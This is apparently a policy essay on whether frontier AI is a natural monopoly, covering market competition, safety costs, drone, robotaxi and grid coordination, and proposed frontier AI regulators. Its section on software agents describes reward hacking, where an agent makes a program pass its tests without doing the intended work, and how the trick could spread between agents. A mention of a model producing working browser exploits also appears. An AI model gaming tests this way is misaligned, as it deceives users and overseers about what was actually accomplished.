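for every way of splitting Q into two smaller quantities, Q₁ and Q₂. For AI models, Q could be the number of requests that users send in a year.

Training a model, the process that sets its internal numbers, costs the same whether the model later answers a thousand requests or a trillion. Each request then adds a small running cost. If training costs *F* and each request costs *v*, one firm spends *F* + *vQ* to answer *Q* requests. Two firms that each train a model spend 2*F* + *vQ* to answer the same requests between them, so a single firm always saves *F*.

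*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) roughly estimates that training a model like OpenAI's GPT-5 may cost about $1 billion, and running ChatGPT for all its users perhaps $5 billion. If those users were the whole market, one firm could serve them for $6 billion. Two identical firms would spend $7 billion in total, and four would spend $9 billion.

Frontier models therefore pass the test, provided that rival models are interchangeable and a bigger company doesn't pay more to answer each request. But spreadsheet programs also pass, as does almost anything that is expensive to design and cheap to copy. McNish complains that scholars now describe natural monopoly in a way that no real industry fits. The cost test has the opposite problem when applied mechanically to software, because it counts too many products as natural monopolies.

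Goldstein and Salib try to show that AI fails the test for natural monopoly by comparing a model to a factory that can supply all the world's ping-pong balls. If demand outgrows it, a second firm might build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. The comparison is weak because an AI company that needs more capacity can copy its model onto more computers without training it again. Their better argument is that the $1 billion a second firm wastes in the example matters much less in a $10 billion market than in a $2 billion one, and customers may get the money back through lower prices or better models.

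### The case for monopoly

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) compared AI with the railways, the electric grid and the telephone network. He argued that regulators might need to control AI's prices and service, partly to limit intrusive data collection. He accepted that developing software costs much less than building a power plant and a grid, so competition in software wastes less. But he argued that the first company on the market collects data from its users before any rival can, and can use the data to improve its product and attract more users.

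Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. They pointed to savings from offering a variety of services as well as from size. One general-purpose model can edit text, plan a holiday and check code, so a company can serve all three kinds of customer without training three models.

The market at the time also supported their view, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Within about a year, 14 companies had models that surpassed it. Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised their analysis in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describing "fierce competition" and a tendency toward concentration that might or might not prevail.

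The tendency toward monopoly comes from rising costs. Spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Suppose customers pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models they use, and each competitive model costs $1 billion a year to develop. Then at most 12 companies can cover their costs. If development costs triple each year while the market only doubles, after two years the market provides $48 billion and each model costs $9 billion, so only five companies can cover their costs. If the market also triples each year, 12 still can. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster, but they thought rising costs had played an important role when Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over the key staff of three smaller AI companies in 2024.

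Low prices don't show whether AI is a natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra noted that in late 2024 the leading companies charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. Such prices are good for customers, but the theory of natural monopoly also predicts them at an early stage. Competing firms push prices down to running costs, nobody recovers the original investment, and eventually some give up. Many online platforms lost money this way for years before one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

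Korinek and Vipra worry most that AI will speed up AI research. A company with a better internal model could develop the next one faster than its rivals, and its lead could grow with each model. Unless further progress became much harder, a company that was once only a few months ahead could end up with a monopoly.

### The case against

Goldstein and Salib answer that followers can match a frontier model cheaply if they wait. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the 19th century, a second railway could soon have competed with the first.

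They also rely on performance growing very slowly with computing power. If it rises with the tenth root of the computing power used in training, a company that used a tenth as much as the leader would still reach about 79 percent of the leader's performance (0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79). That might be enough for summarizing emails, but an operator who wanted AI to help run a power grid might care a great deal about the remaining 21 percent.

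Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, was much better than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train it, while GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. They concede this but reply that GPT-4's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's published methods.

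They think user data matters less than it did in 2022. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve difficult problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires engineers who can build good problems whose answers a computer can check. More user data can even do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI found that too much training on users' reactions had made a model flatter people. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also calls regulators' fears about data overstated, and Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of improvement.

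AI that acts in the physical world may be an exception. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, a case where they admit data from use could become important again. A company with thousands of driverless cars on the road may see rare hazards that a newcomer can't easily simulate. The data advantage could therefore be greatest in some safety-critical uses.

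AI models also lack the network effect that helped end telephone competition, since nobody needs to use the same chatbot as their neighbors. Different models suit different people and tasks. In a 2026 survey reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half the developers used both closed models, which their makers keep to themselves, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

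### The market in late 2026

The best test of the two sides' claims is how far followers trail the leaders. By this measure, the market still looks competitive, though less so for some abilities than others.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on a common index on December 3, 2026. The leading model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Open-weight models used to take much longer to catch up. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, they took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in early 2023.

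Other measurements show the followers further behind. The research organization Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models in the first five months of 2026 at four months, up from three in its previous study. It counted a model as having caught up if the difference in scores could plausibly be chance. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag was six months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to what customers experience. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the lag in computer security, which matters for protecting infrastructure, was longer than Epoch AI's general average.

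All these figures compare released models. The leading companies may keep better ones for themselves, and Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop would start with those. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind in the length of software tasks they could complete, which meant that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the length that closed models could handle doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

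Fewer companies operate at the frontier than just below it. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four at the frontier. According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index on September 1 were closed, and the next four were open-weight. New competitors were still arriving. Thinking Machines, an American startup, released a large open-weight model on July 15, a day before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

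The followers put pressure on prices. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, reports that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60 percent as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. But Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculated in July that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2. In August DeepSeek, one of the followers, more than doubled its price for output.

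Many customers are willing to switch. Mozilla reports that open-weight models made up eight of the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses. Chinese companies built seven of the eight. OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to shop around, so its figures overstate open-weight models' share of the whole market. Larger companies have switched too. In November the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among American businesses using Chinese models, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

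### What could slow the followers down

Much of this competition depends on a few Chinese companies, and the U.S. government is making their work harder. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to rented chips abroad.

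Washington also objects to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September, three U.S. security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Goldstein and Salib's argument is weaker than it looks, because leading developers could slow their competitors by guarding their models' answers more closely.

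If American customers lost access to all Chinese models, they could turn to Ergo, and the open-weight lag would be about six months instead of three. That is still a short lead for a would-be monopolist, and several closed models would remain as competitors. Restrictions would have to widen the lag much further before a single supplier became likely.

The markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates that Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips, and finds that three companies dominated cloud computing. Giving away a model's weights does not help a newcomer obtain chips. Goldstein and Salib agree that the chip market is more concentrated than the model market, though they note that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to challenge Nvidia. Having few suppliers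 of chips or cloud computing could limit competition in models even if the economics of training did not.

### Would price regulation do harm?

Goldstein and Salib oppose utility-style control of prices and quality even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They argue that this control would require a regulator to decide what a good product looks like. Leading AI researchers disagree about how to make progress, so a regulator, like anyone else, would probably choose badly. Goldstein and Salib want many companies to make large bets, even though most will fail.

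Goldstein and Salib add that some market power can be useful. They cite Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. They take this work to show that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to make them try hard but can still profit from success. A frontier company can charge high prices for a few months until followers catch up, and then has to improve its model to charge them again. Goldstein and Salib suspect that this is close to ideal, and recommend doing nothing about market power for now.

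Rate-of-return regulation suits water pipes, which last for decades, but it would fit AI badly. A commission would have to approve a training run before anyone knew whether it would work, and the model might be out of date before the hearings ended.

But price control is only one tool of utility law. Goldstein and Salib criticize the older regulated monopoly, and regulators now rely more on access rules. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that such rules can increase innovation. A company that owns a leading model and also sells applications has reason to favor its own. A duty to treat outside developers equally would protect them, much as the Carterfone decision protected people who wanted to attach their own equipment to the telephone network. Goldstein and Salib say little against such tools, and accept that measures designed to increase competition fit their analysis.

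Narechania and Sitaraman also object to waiting. They argue that the structure of the industry is fairly stable even though its products change quickly, and that delay gives large companies time to gain political influence. Antitrust cases can take years and deal with one abuse at a time. These are good reasons to prepare rules on access now, but weaker reasons for price control, because followers are already doing much of what a price regulator would do.

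### What safety adds to the bill

Safety could change these calculations, because much of the cost of making a model safe is fixed. A company has to test a new model for dangerous abilities, pay auditors, and protect its weights from theft, however many customers it has. If this costs $200 million a year, a company that answers 100 billion requests a year spends 0.2 cents per request on safety, while a rival that answers 10 billion spends 2 cents.

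In 2024, OpenAI charged about one cent for a reply of 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process). Safety spending would add a fifth to that price for the larger company and triple it for the smaller one. In the cost test, this spending raises *F*, so it increases the saving from having one firm.

The $200 million is only an illustration, and frontier developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. Most existing estimates are for ordinary products. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the think tank CEPS and its partners estimated that a company making high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Costs like these would burden a small startup but be trivial for a company that spends $1 billion on training. They do not include defending a frontier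 model against foreign spies, which could cost far more.

Some safety costs also grow with use. A company with ten times as many customers has more conversations to monitor and more incidents to investigate, and probably more lawsuits. Competitors can share other costs. A government institute or an industry body could develop one set of tests for everyone, much as the FCC set a single standard for telephone equipment.

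Lawmakers can also exempt small companies from safety requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, put their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $200 million safety program would take 40 percent of revenue at a company just above that threshold, but only 0.8 percent at OpenAI, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $25 billion by March 2026. The threshold protects new competitors, but it also exempts small companies from these duties even when their models are dangerous.

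Safety rules could restrict competition more directly by stopping companies from releasing model weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A company cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments will have to sacrifice some competition for safety. They also warn that companies in a close race may skimp on safety research.

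A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would remove the cheapest competitors, which is the best economic argument that safety leads to monopoly in AI. The market would still be far from a single firm, because several companies with closed models already pay for testing and security while competing on price.

### Making models and running networks

A company that made every AI model in the world would not necessarily coordinate the infrastructure that relied on them. Nvidia has come close to a monopoly in AI chips without directing the data centers that use them. If every grid operator in North America bought its software from one company, each would still balance its own area, and someone would still have to decide who could cut off customers in Ohio. The software company would not be the system operator, although having every operator depend on it would be a danger in itself.

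A network can also have one coordinator and many suppliers. The FAA, for example, could buy its planning software from a different company when the contract ends. If training frontier models were a natural monopoly, that would be a reason to regulate whoever trained them. It would not show that driverless cars, drones or power stations need a common controller, because that depends on how those machines interact.

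## Where AI already runs vehicles, drones and grids, is control being centralized?

So far, governments have centralized the rules for these networks much more than their operation. Competing companies fly delivery drones and run driverless taxis under common safety requirements. Power grids and railways had central control rooms long before AI, and their operators use AI mainly for advice. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, often work together with no operator in charge.

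| | How tightly coupled | Who coordinates | Who regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivery drones** | Loosely before takeoff, tightly in the air | Service companies that share flight plans | Aviation authorities |
| **Driverless taxis** | Tightly within one company's fleet, loosely between fleets | Each company, for its own cars | State agencies in California, national and local authorities in China |
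| **Grids and railways** | Tightly | Existing control rooms | Energy and rail regulators |
| **Software agents** | Depends on what they share | Whoever deploys them, using common protocols | No dedicated regulator |

### How drones share the sky

Airliners need a controller partly because they can't stop in midair. A delivery drone can wait on the ground until its route is clear, and it can often land early if something goes wrong. But once two drones are flying toward the same spot, they may have only seconds to avoid each other. Drone traffic systems are therefore designed to resolve conflicts before takeoff, using software that compares flight plans.

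The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) lets countries set up zones, known as U-space, where drones may fly only with services from a certified provider. A drone operator can choose a certified company or become certified and provide the services itself. Either way, every flight needs authorization.

Suppose company A has authorized a flight that will cross a park between 10:02 and 10:04. A customer of company B then asks for a route that crosses the same spot, at the same height, at 10:03. Company B has to check the request against all the authorizations in the zone, including A's. It refuses the request because of the overlap, but it may propose an alternative, such as leaving three minutes later. Requests with equal priority are handled in the order they arrive. Special operations, such as police and medical flights, have priority over ordinary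 deliveries. The companies must also change or withdraw authorizations when necessary, for example if a crewed aircraft nearby is in an emergency.

"First come, first served" works only if the companies agree on who came first. If A and B each receive a request in the same second, each could approve its own customer's flight before learning of the other request. The regulation requires the companies to make "proper arrangements" for conflicting requests but does not designate anyone to settle disputes.

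A country can also give one organization the exclusive right to supply a zone's common information, which includes the zone's boundaries, temporary flight restrictions, and a list of the certified companies with their terms. The exclusive provider does not authorize flights, and it must give everyone the same data at the same speed. This is a monopoly over one narrow service, much like the delivery wires in New Jersey's electricity system. The competing companies also have a utility-style duty to handle traffic data without discriminating by sender or receiver, which is close to common carriage but with several carriers.

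In the American design, the FAA sets the rules and private service suppliers exchange flight plans using a technical standard from ASTM International. In July 2024 the FAA let two drone delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, share airspace near Dallas in this way.

To handle simultaneous requests, the ASTM standard has suppliers keep a shared index of which of them has flights planned in each area. Before company B can add a flight, it looks up the area, finds that A has a plan there, and asks A directly for the details. B then has to prove that it has seen the latest version of every plan nearby. If A has added or changed a plan in the meantime, the index rejects B's entry, and B must check again. The first plan to enter the index normally keeps its place, and a later plan of equal priority has to go around it or wait.

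Several organizations can run synchronized copies of this index, so no single organization has to own it. But everyone has to use the same index, since two separate ones could each accept a flight through the same spot. Drones therefore need a shared record but not a single operator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on U-space also refers to the ASTM standard, so the two systems differ more in their legal form than in how they resolve conflicts.

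The FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline for Part 108, the general American rule for flying drones beyond the operator's sight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The agency published a proposal on August 7, 2025, and the final version has been with the White House's regulatory reviewers since July 10, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, companies need individual permission for such flights.

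One disputed part of the proposed rule would make some crewed aircraft give way to drones if those aircraft are outside the system and do not broadcast their position electronically. In January the FAA reopened public comments on it, and GAO later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The airlines had a similar problem in 1935, when they could coordinate with each other but not with private pilots. As then, the solution probably requires a rule that binds everyone in the same airspace, but it does not require one company to fly all the drones.

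### Robotaxis that stop together

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in one company's fleet are tightly coupled, unlike ordinary taxis, because they run much the same software and rely on the same remote staff when the software cannot determine what to do. Cars from different companies share the road but not the software or the staff, so each company is the system operator of its own fleet.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best-documented failure of this kind. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The employee can advise the car but does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025)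 reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog, which left cars waiting at intersections for an answer.

Sources disagree on the size of the failure. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages, based on Waymo's data, and quotes a company spokesperson as saying that just over 800 cars entered the area. If the news site's figures are right, each car stopped about twice on average, and SFCTA probably counted stoppages as cars.

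Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A group of that size can quickly fall behind. Suppose 800 cars are in the area, all 70 assistants are available, each request takes one minute, and a car stands still until it gets its answer. If each moving car needs help every 16 minutes, the assistants can keep up, and about 50 cars are stopped at any moment. If each needs help every 8 minutes, 560 moving cars are enough to keep all 70 assistants busy, and the other 240 are stopped. Doubling how often each moving car needs help therefore produces about five times as many stopped cars. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a shared queue can tightly couple cars that never touch each other.

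A car that stops when its software can't handle a situation is usually safe for its passengers, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can be dangerous for a city. SFCTA reports that the stopped Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

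Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in the city than human drivers. That is a strong record if it is right, but it doesn't measure how prone the fleet is to stopping all at once.

Waymo used its central control to end the problem. It suspended service in the area, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in groups. For the longer term, it chose to make the cars less dependent on the center. It sent the whole fleet software updates with more information about power cuts, so that the cars could more decisively cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures, and San Francisco's supervisors pressed it to have more staff ready. The difficulty, which Perrow would have recognized, was that everyone needed the people at the center at the same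 moment.

A similar failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Reuters (2026) cited a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were affected, and the police blamed a "system failure". They traced the trouble to the robotaxi system itself, whereas an outside event had overloaded the fleet in San Francisco. A fault in one company's system could therefore block roads even if traffic lights and other companies' cars kept working.

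### Regulators reached for permits

Neither California nor China responded by putting all robotaxis under one operator. They put conditions on the companies' permission to drive.

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets the conditions for charging passengers (CPUC, 2026). The CPUC also regulates electricity and water companies, but it has not given any robotaxi company a territory protected from competition. San Francisco cannot regulate the cars, although its firefighters had to move some of them.

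In January 2026, the commission questioned Waymo about the blackout. A company representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge reprimanded Waymo for at first refusing to disclose the number of stoppages, which it called a trade secret. At a city hearing in March, the company still would not say how many cars it had for each remote operator. That ratio matters to the safety of a fleet that relies on remote help, much as spare capacity matters to the safety of a power grid.

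California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the agency adopted in April. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Remote staff must meet standards for training and qualifications. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or driving in bad weather without taking away its permit.

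The power to clear an area gives the state a little central control, because an official can give every fleet the same order at once. But the official can only order cars to leave or stay out, and each company works out how to do it. This is more like a police officer closing a street than a controller directing aircraft. It also works only if the companies can reach their cars, which a failure like Wuhan's might prevent.

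California's DMV restricted Waymo's permits, barring it from the state's freeways from November 11, after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo had already faced restrictions after similar incidents in May, and that the ban will last until the company shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

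The state imposed the ban through Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The ban applies to the whole fleet. If human drivers had entered the closure, the state would normally punish only those drivers. But all of Waymo's cars might make the same mistake, so it makes sense to restrict all of them until the software improves. The order does not cover other companies' cars, which run different software.

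China's response was broader at first. The authorities suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months after Wuhan and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) reports that Momenta got a license to test in Shenzhen that month. In October the carmaker Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). China let more companies in, though it could have used the suspension to create a single national operator.

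In August, China's industry ministry also published the country's first mandatory safety standard for advanced automated driving. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that manufacturers must manage safety from design through to use on the road, and test their systems in simulation, on closed courses and in traffic. The rules take effect on July 1, 2027, and require a way to override and deactivate the system, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

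Permits can still concentrate a market without anyone intending it. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, six have permits to test without one, and only Waymo has a deployment permit, though the document's other figures are inconsistent on this last point. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, lost its permits for driverless testing and deployment. Under the April rules, a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each stage before it can deploy ordinary cars, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Like other fixed safety costs, this requirement is hardest on small companies. Waymo's position in California somewhat supports the claim that safety rules favor large firms, but it is weaker support for the claim that roads need a single coordinator, because the state has not closed the market to others.

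### Advice in the control room

Grids and railways already have someone in charge of each area or stretch of track, so AI cannot create the need for a coordinator there. But it could change how much the coordinator decides and how large an area one control room can handle.

In most known cases, AI advises by forecasting demand, wind and sunshine, and people or conventional software use the forecasts to schedule power stations. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would test a program called Genie, which uses generative AI to analyze reports of equipment going out of service. MISO lacked this kind of information in 2003, when its picture of the grid omitted failed lines. A program that read the reports correctly could help, but operators would also need to know when it had stopped working.

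Researchers have gone further in simulations. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has organized competitions in which AI programs control a model grid, reconnecting lines at substations to relieve overloads. In a 2021 round, the programs also had to warn a human operator when they expected problems they could not handle. The organizers limited the number of warnings because an operator who gets too many will start ignoring them. In this design, the AI handles ordinary conditions and hands over to a person in difficult ones, but a person who has had little to do for hours may not be ready to take over in an emergency.

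Railways more strictly separate AI advice from the systems that prevent accidents. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, has used AI on some commuter networks, including Stuttgart's, to suggest how dispatchers should reorder trains after a delay. A bad suggestion could make the delay worse but should not cause a collision, because a separate system called interlocking prevents dispatchers from setting conflicting routes. Interlocking follows fixed rules that engineers can check in advance, so a railway can use an AI program that nobody fully understands, as long as the program cannot override the interlocking.

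The power grid also has automatic protection, but it is a less complete safeguard because in 2003, relays that protected one line overloaded others. An AI program that recommended risky power flows could therefore cause widespread damage even if every relay worked. The N-1 criterion gives people some time to catch such mistakes, but nobody has time to review a recommendation once a cascade starts.

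Software could make larger control areas practical, as in air traffic control, but the decision to merge control rooms would also depend on local knowledge.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI programs but not the structure of the networks they help run. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, the Act's preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect equipment or people but are not needed for the service to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A program that forecasts electricity demand may therefore fall outside the high-risk category,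 even though a bad forecast could leave a grid short of power.

Makers of high-risk systems must assess the risks, show that the system is accurate and secure, and have it keep logs. They must design it so that people can understand its output and can override or stop it. A grid company that uses such a system must assign trained people to oversee it. Makers of infrastructure systems generally check their own compliance, with no outside examiner, which is looser than the FCC's registration of telephone equipment.

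The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure. AI built into trains, cars and drones mostly comes under the existing safety laws for those products, and the Act requires officials to take its standards into account when they write new rules under those laws. The EU has thus divided authority over AI in infrastructure among several sets of specialized regulators.

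### Agents with no operator

Software agents are harder to fit into this pattern because they can affect each other without sharing roads, power lines or airspace. One agent may write a program, another test it and a third decide whether to use it. A harmful pattern of behavior could spread between them through the information they share.

One such habit is reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. For example, an agent might make a program pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Other agents that can see its work might copy the trick, and agents that learn from them might copy it too.

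Agents that influenced each other like this would be coupled in a way that resembles the computer virus in Kunreuther and Heal's model more than the bomb in the airline bag. Suppose each cheating agent is connected to four honest ones, and each of those has a 40 percent chance of copying it. One cheater then produces 1.6 more on average, and cheating keeps spreading. With two connections, it produces 0.8, and cheating tends to die out. These numbers are invented, but in any such case the number of connections can matter as much as each agent's honesty.

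A central supervisor would not necessarily stop this. A supervisor who could only mark work as acceptable or not would miss some of the cheating and leave the trick where other agents could see it. Supervision might work better with the power to remove the cheating agent or hide its work from the others. A company can build this form of decoupling into its own system without waiting for a regulator.

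For now, agents from different companies coordinate mostly through shared protocols. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which gives AI models a standard way to connect to outside tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets one agent find out what another can do and send it a task. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. This has somewhat centralized rule-making, but companies can use the protocols without giving anyone else control of their agents.

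These protocols do less than the standard for drone flights. They specify how agents exchange messages, but generally not which agent should give way when two want incompatible things. Often another system resolves the conflict, as when an airline's database sells the last seat on a flight to one of two agents trying to buy it. Two agents that control the same pump might have no such system, so the pump's owner would have to give one of them priority, as with the gates of a dam.

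## How far has utility-style control of frontier AI gone?

A state can control robotaxis through permits to use its roads, but a company needs no such permit to sell a frontier model it has trained. In 2026, the debate over controlling these models was therefore mostly about who should test them before release and whether anyone could stop a company from offering them. That summer, the U.S. government held back two companies' leading models, although it had no law written for the purpose and no regulator to apply one.

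### What each proposal would centralize

Sitaraman's approach is the closest to traditional utility law. In October 2026, he asked lawmakers which layers of the AI industry need regulation and which of utility law's tools suit each layer. He points out that traditional utility law was meant to get infrastructure built as well as to restrain its owners, and that many of its rules protected businesses from other businesses.

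His center at Vanderbilt University has published more specific proposals. *AI Neutrality* deals with startups that depend on other companies' models. *After the AI Crash* suggests that if the investment boom collapsed, Congress could turn stranded data centers into a public cloud, adopt utility-style rules, and pass a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the Depression-era law that separated commercial and investment banks.

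The features Sitaraman finds in most utilities fit the four layers unevenly. Cloud computing fits best, because it is a service with few large suppliers and many businesses depend on it. Chips are goods that buyers can resell, so they fit less well, even though Nvidia dominates the market. A closed model is also a service, but its owner has less power over customers who can download an open-weight model instead. Applications usually face the most competition. Utility-style regulation would centralize duties to customers, whether or not the models were dangerous.

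In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares frontier models to airplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposes that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favoritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

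Amodei borrows from the FAA, which directs air traffic and certifies aircraft, but he takes only the certification. Boeing and Airbus each need approval for new airliners and still compete to sell them. Amodei's plan would centralize rule-making and give the state one direct power, a veto over releases, while each company would still own and run its models.

OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release, and that most of what the plan needs to work does not exist yet.

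In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposes a self-regulatory organization for AI. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would pay most of the cost, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) notes that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry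 if the dangers grew.

NERC is already a body of this kind for the electric grid. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses NERC and FINRA as models but tries to fix a weakness in NERC's design. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot penalize an inadequate response. Thomas would let the supervising agency write the rule itself if the AI body failed to. He would also give independent members two or three more board seats than industry, similar to FINRA's board of 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so that no single AI developer could gain influence by threatening to withhold its share.

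The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former officials and policy specialists, raises concerns about industry funding. It compares the arrangement to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. It proposes letting industry pay for shared testing equipment but using only outside money to define what counts as safe. It also describes a security problem that FINRA has never had. A test that reveals a new way to attack computers is a national security secret, and a body with early access to every company's models would be an obvious target for spies.

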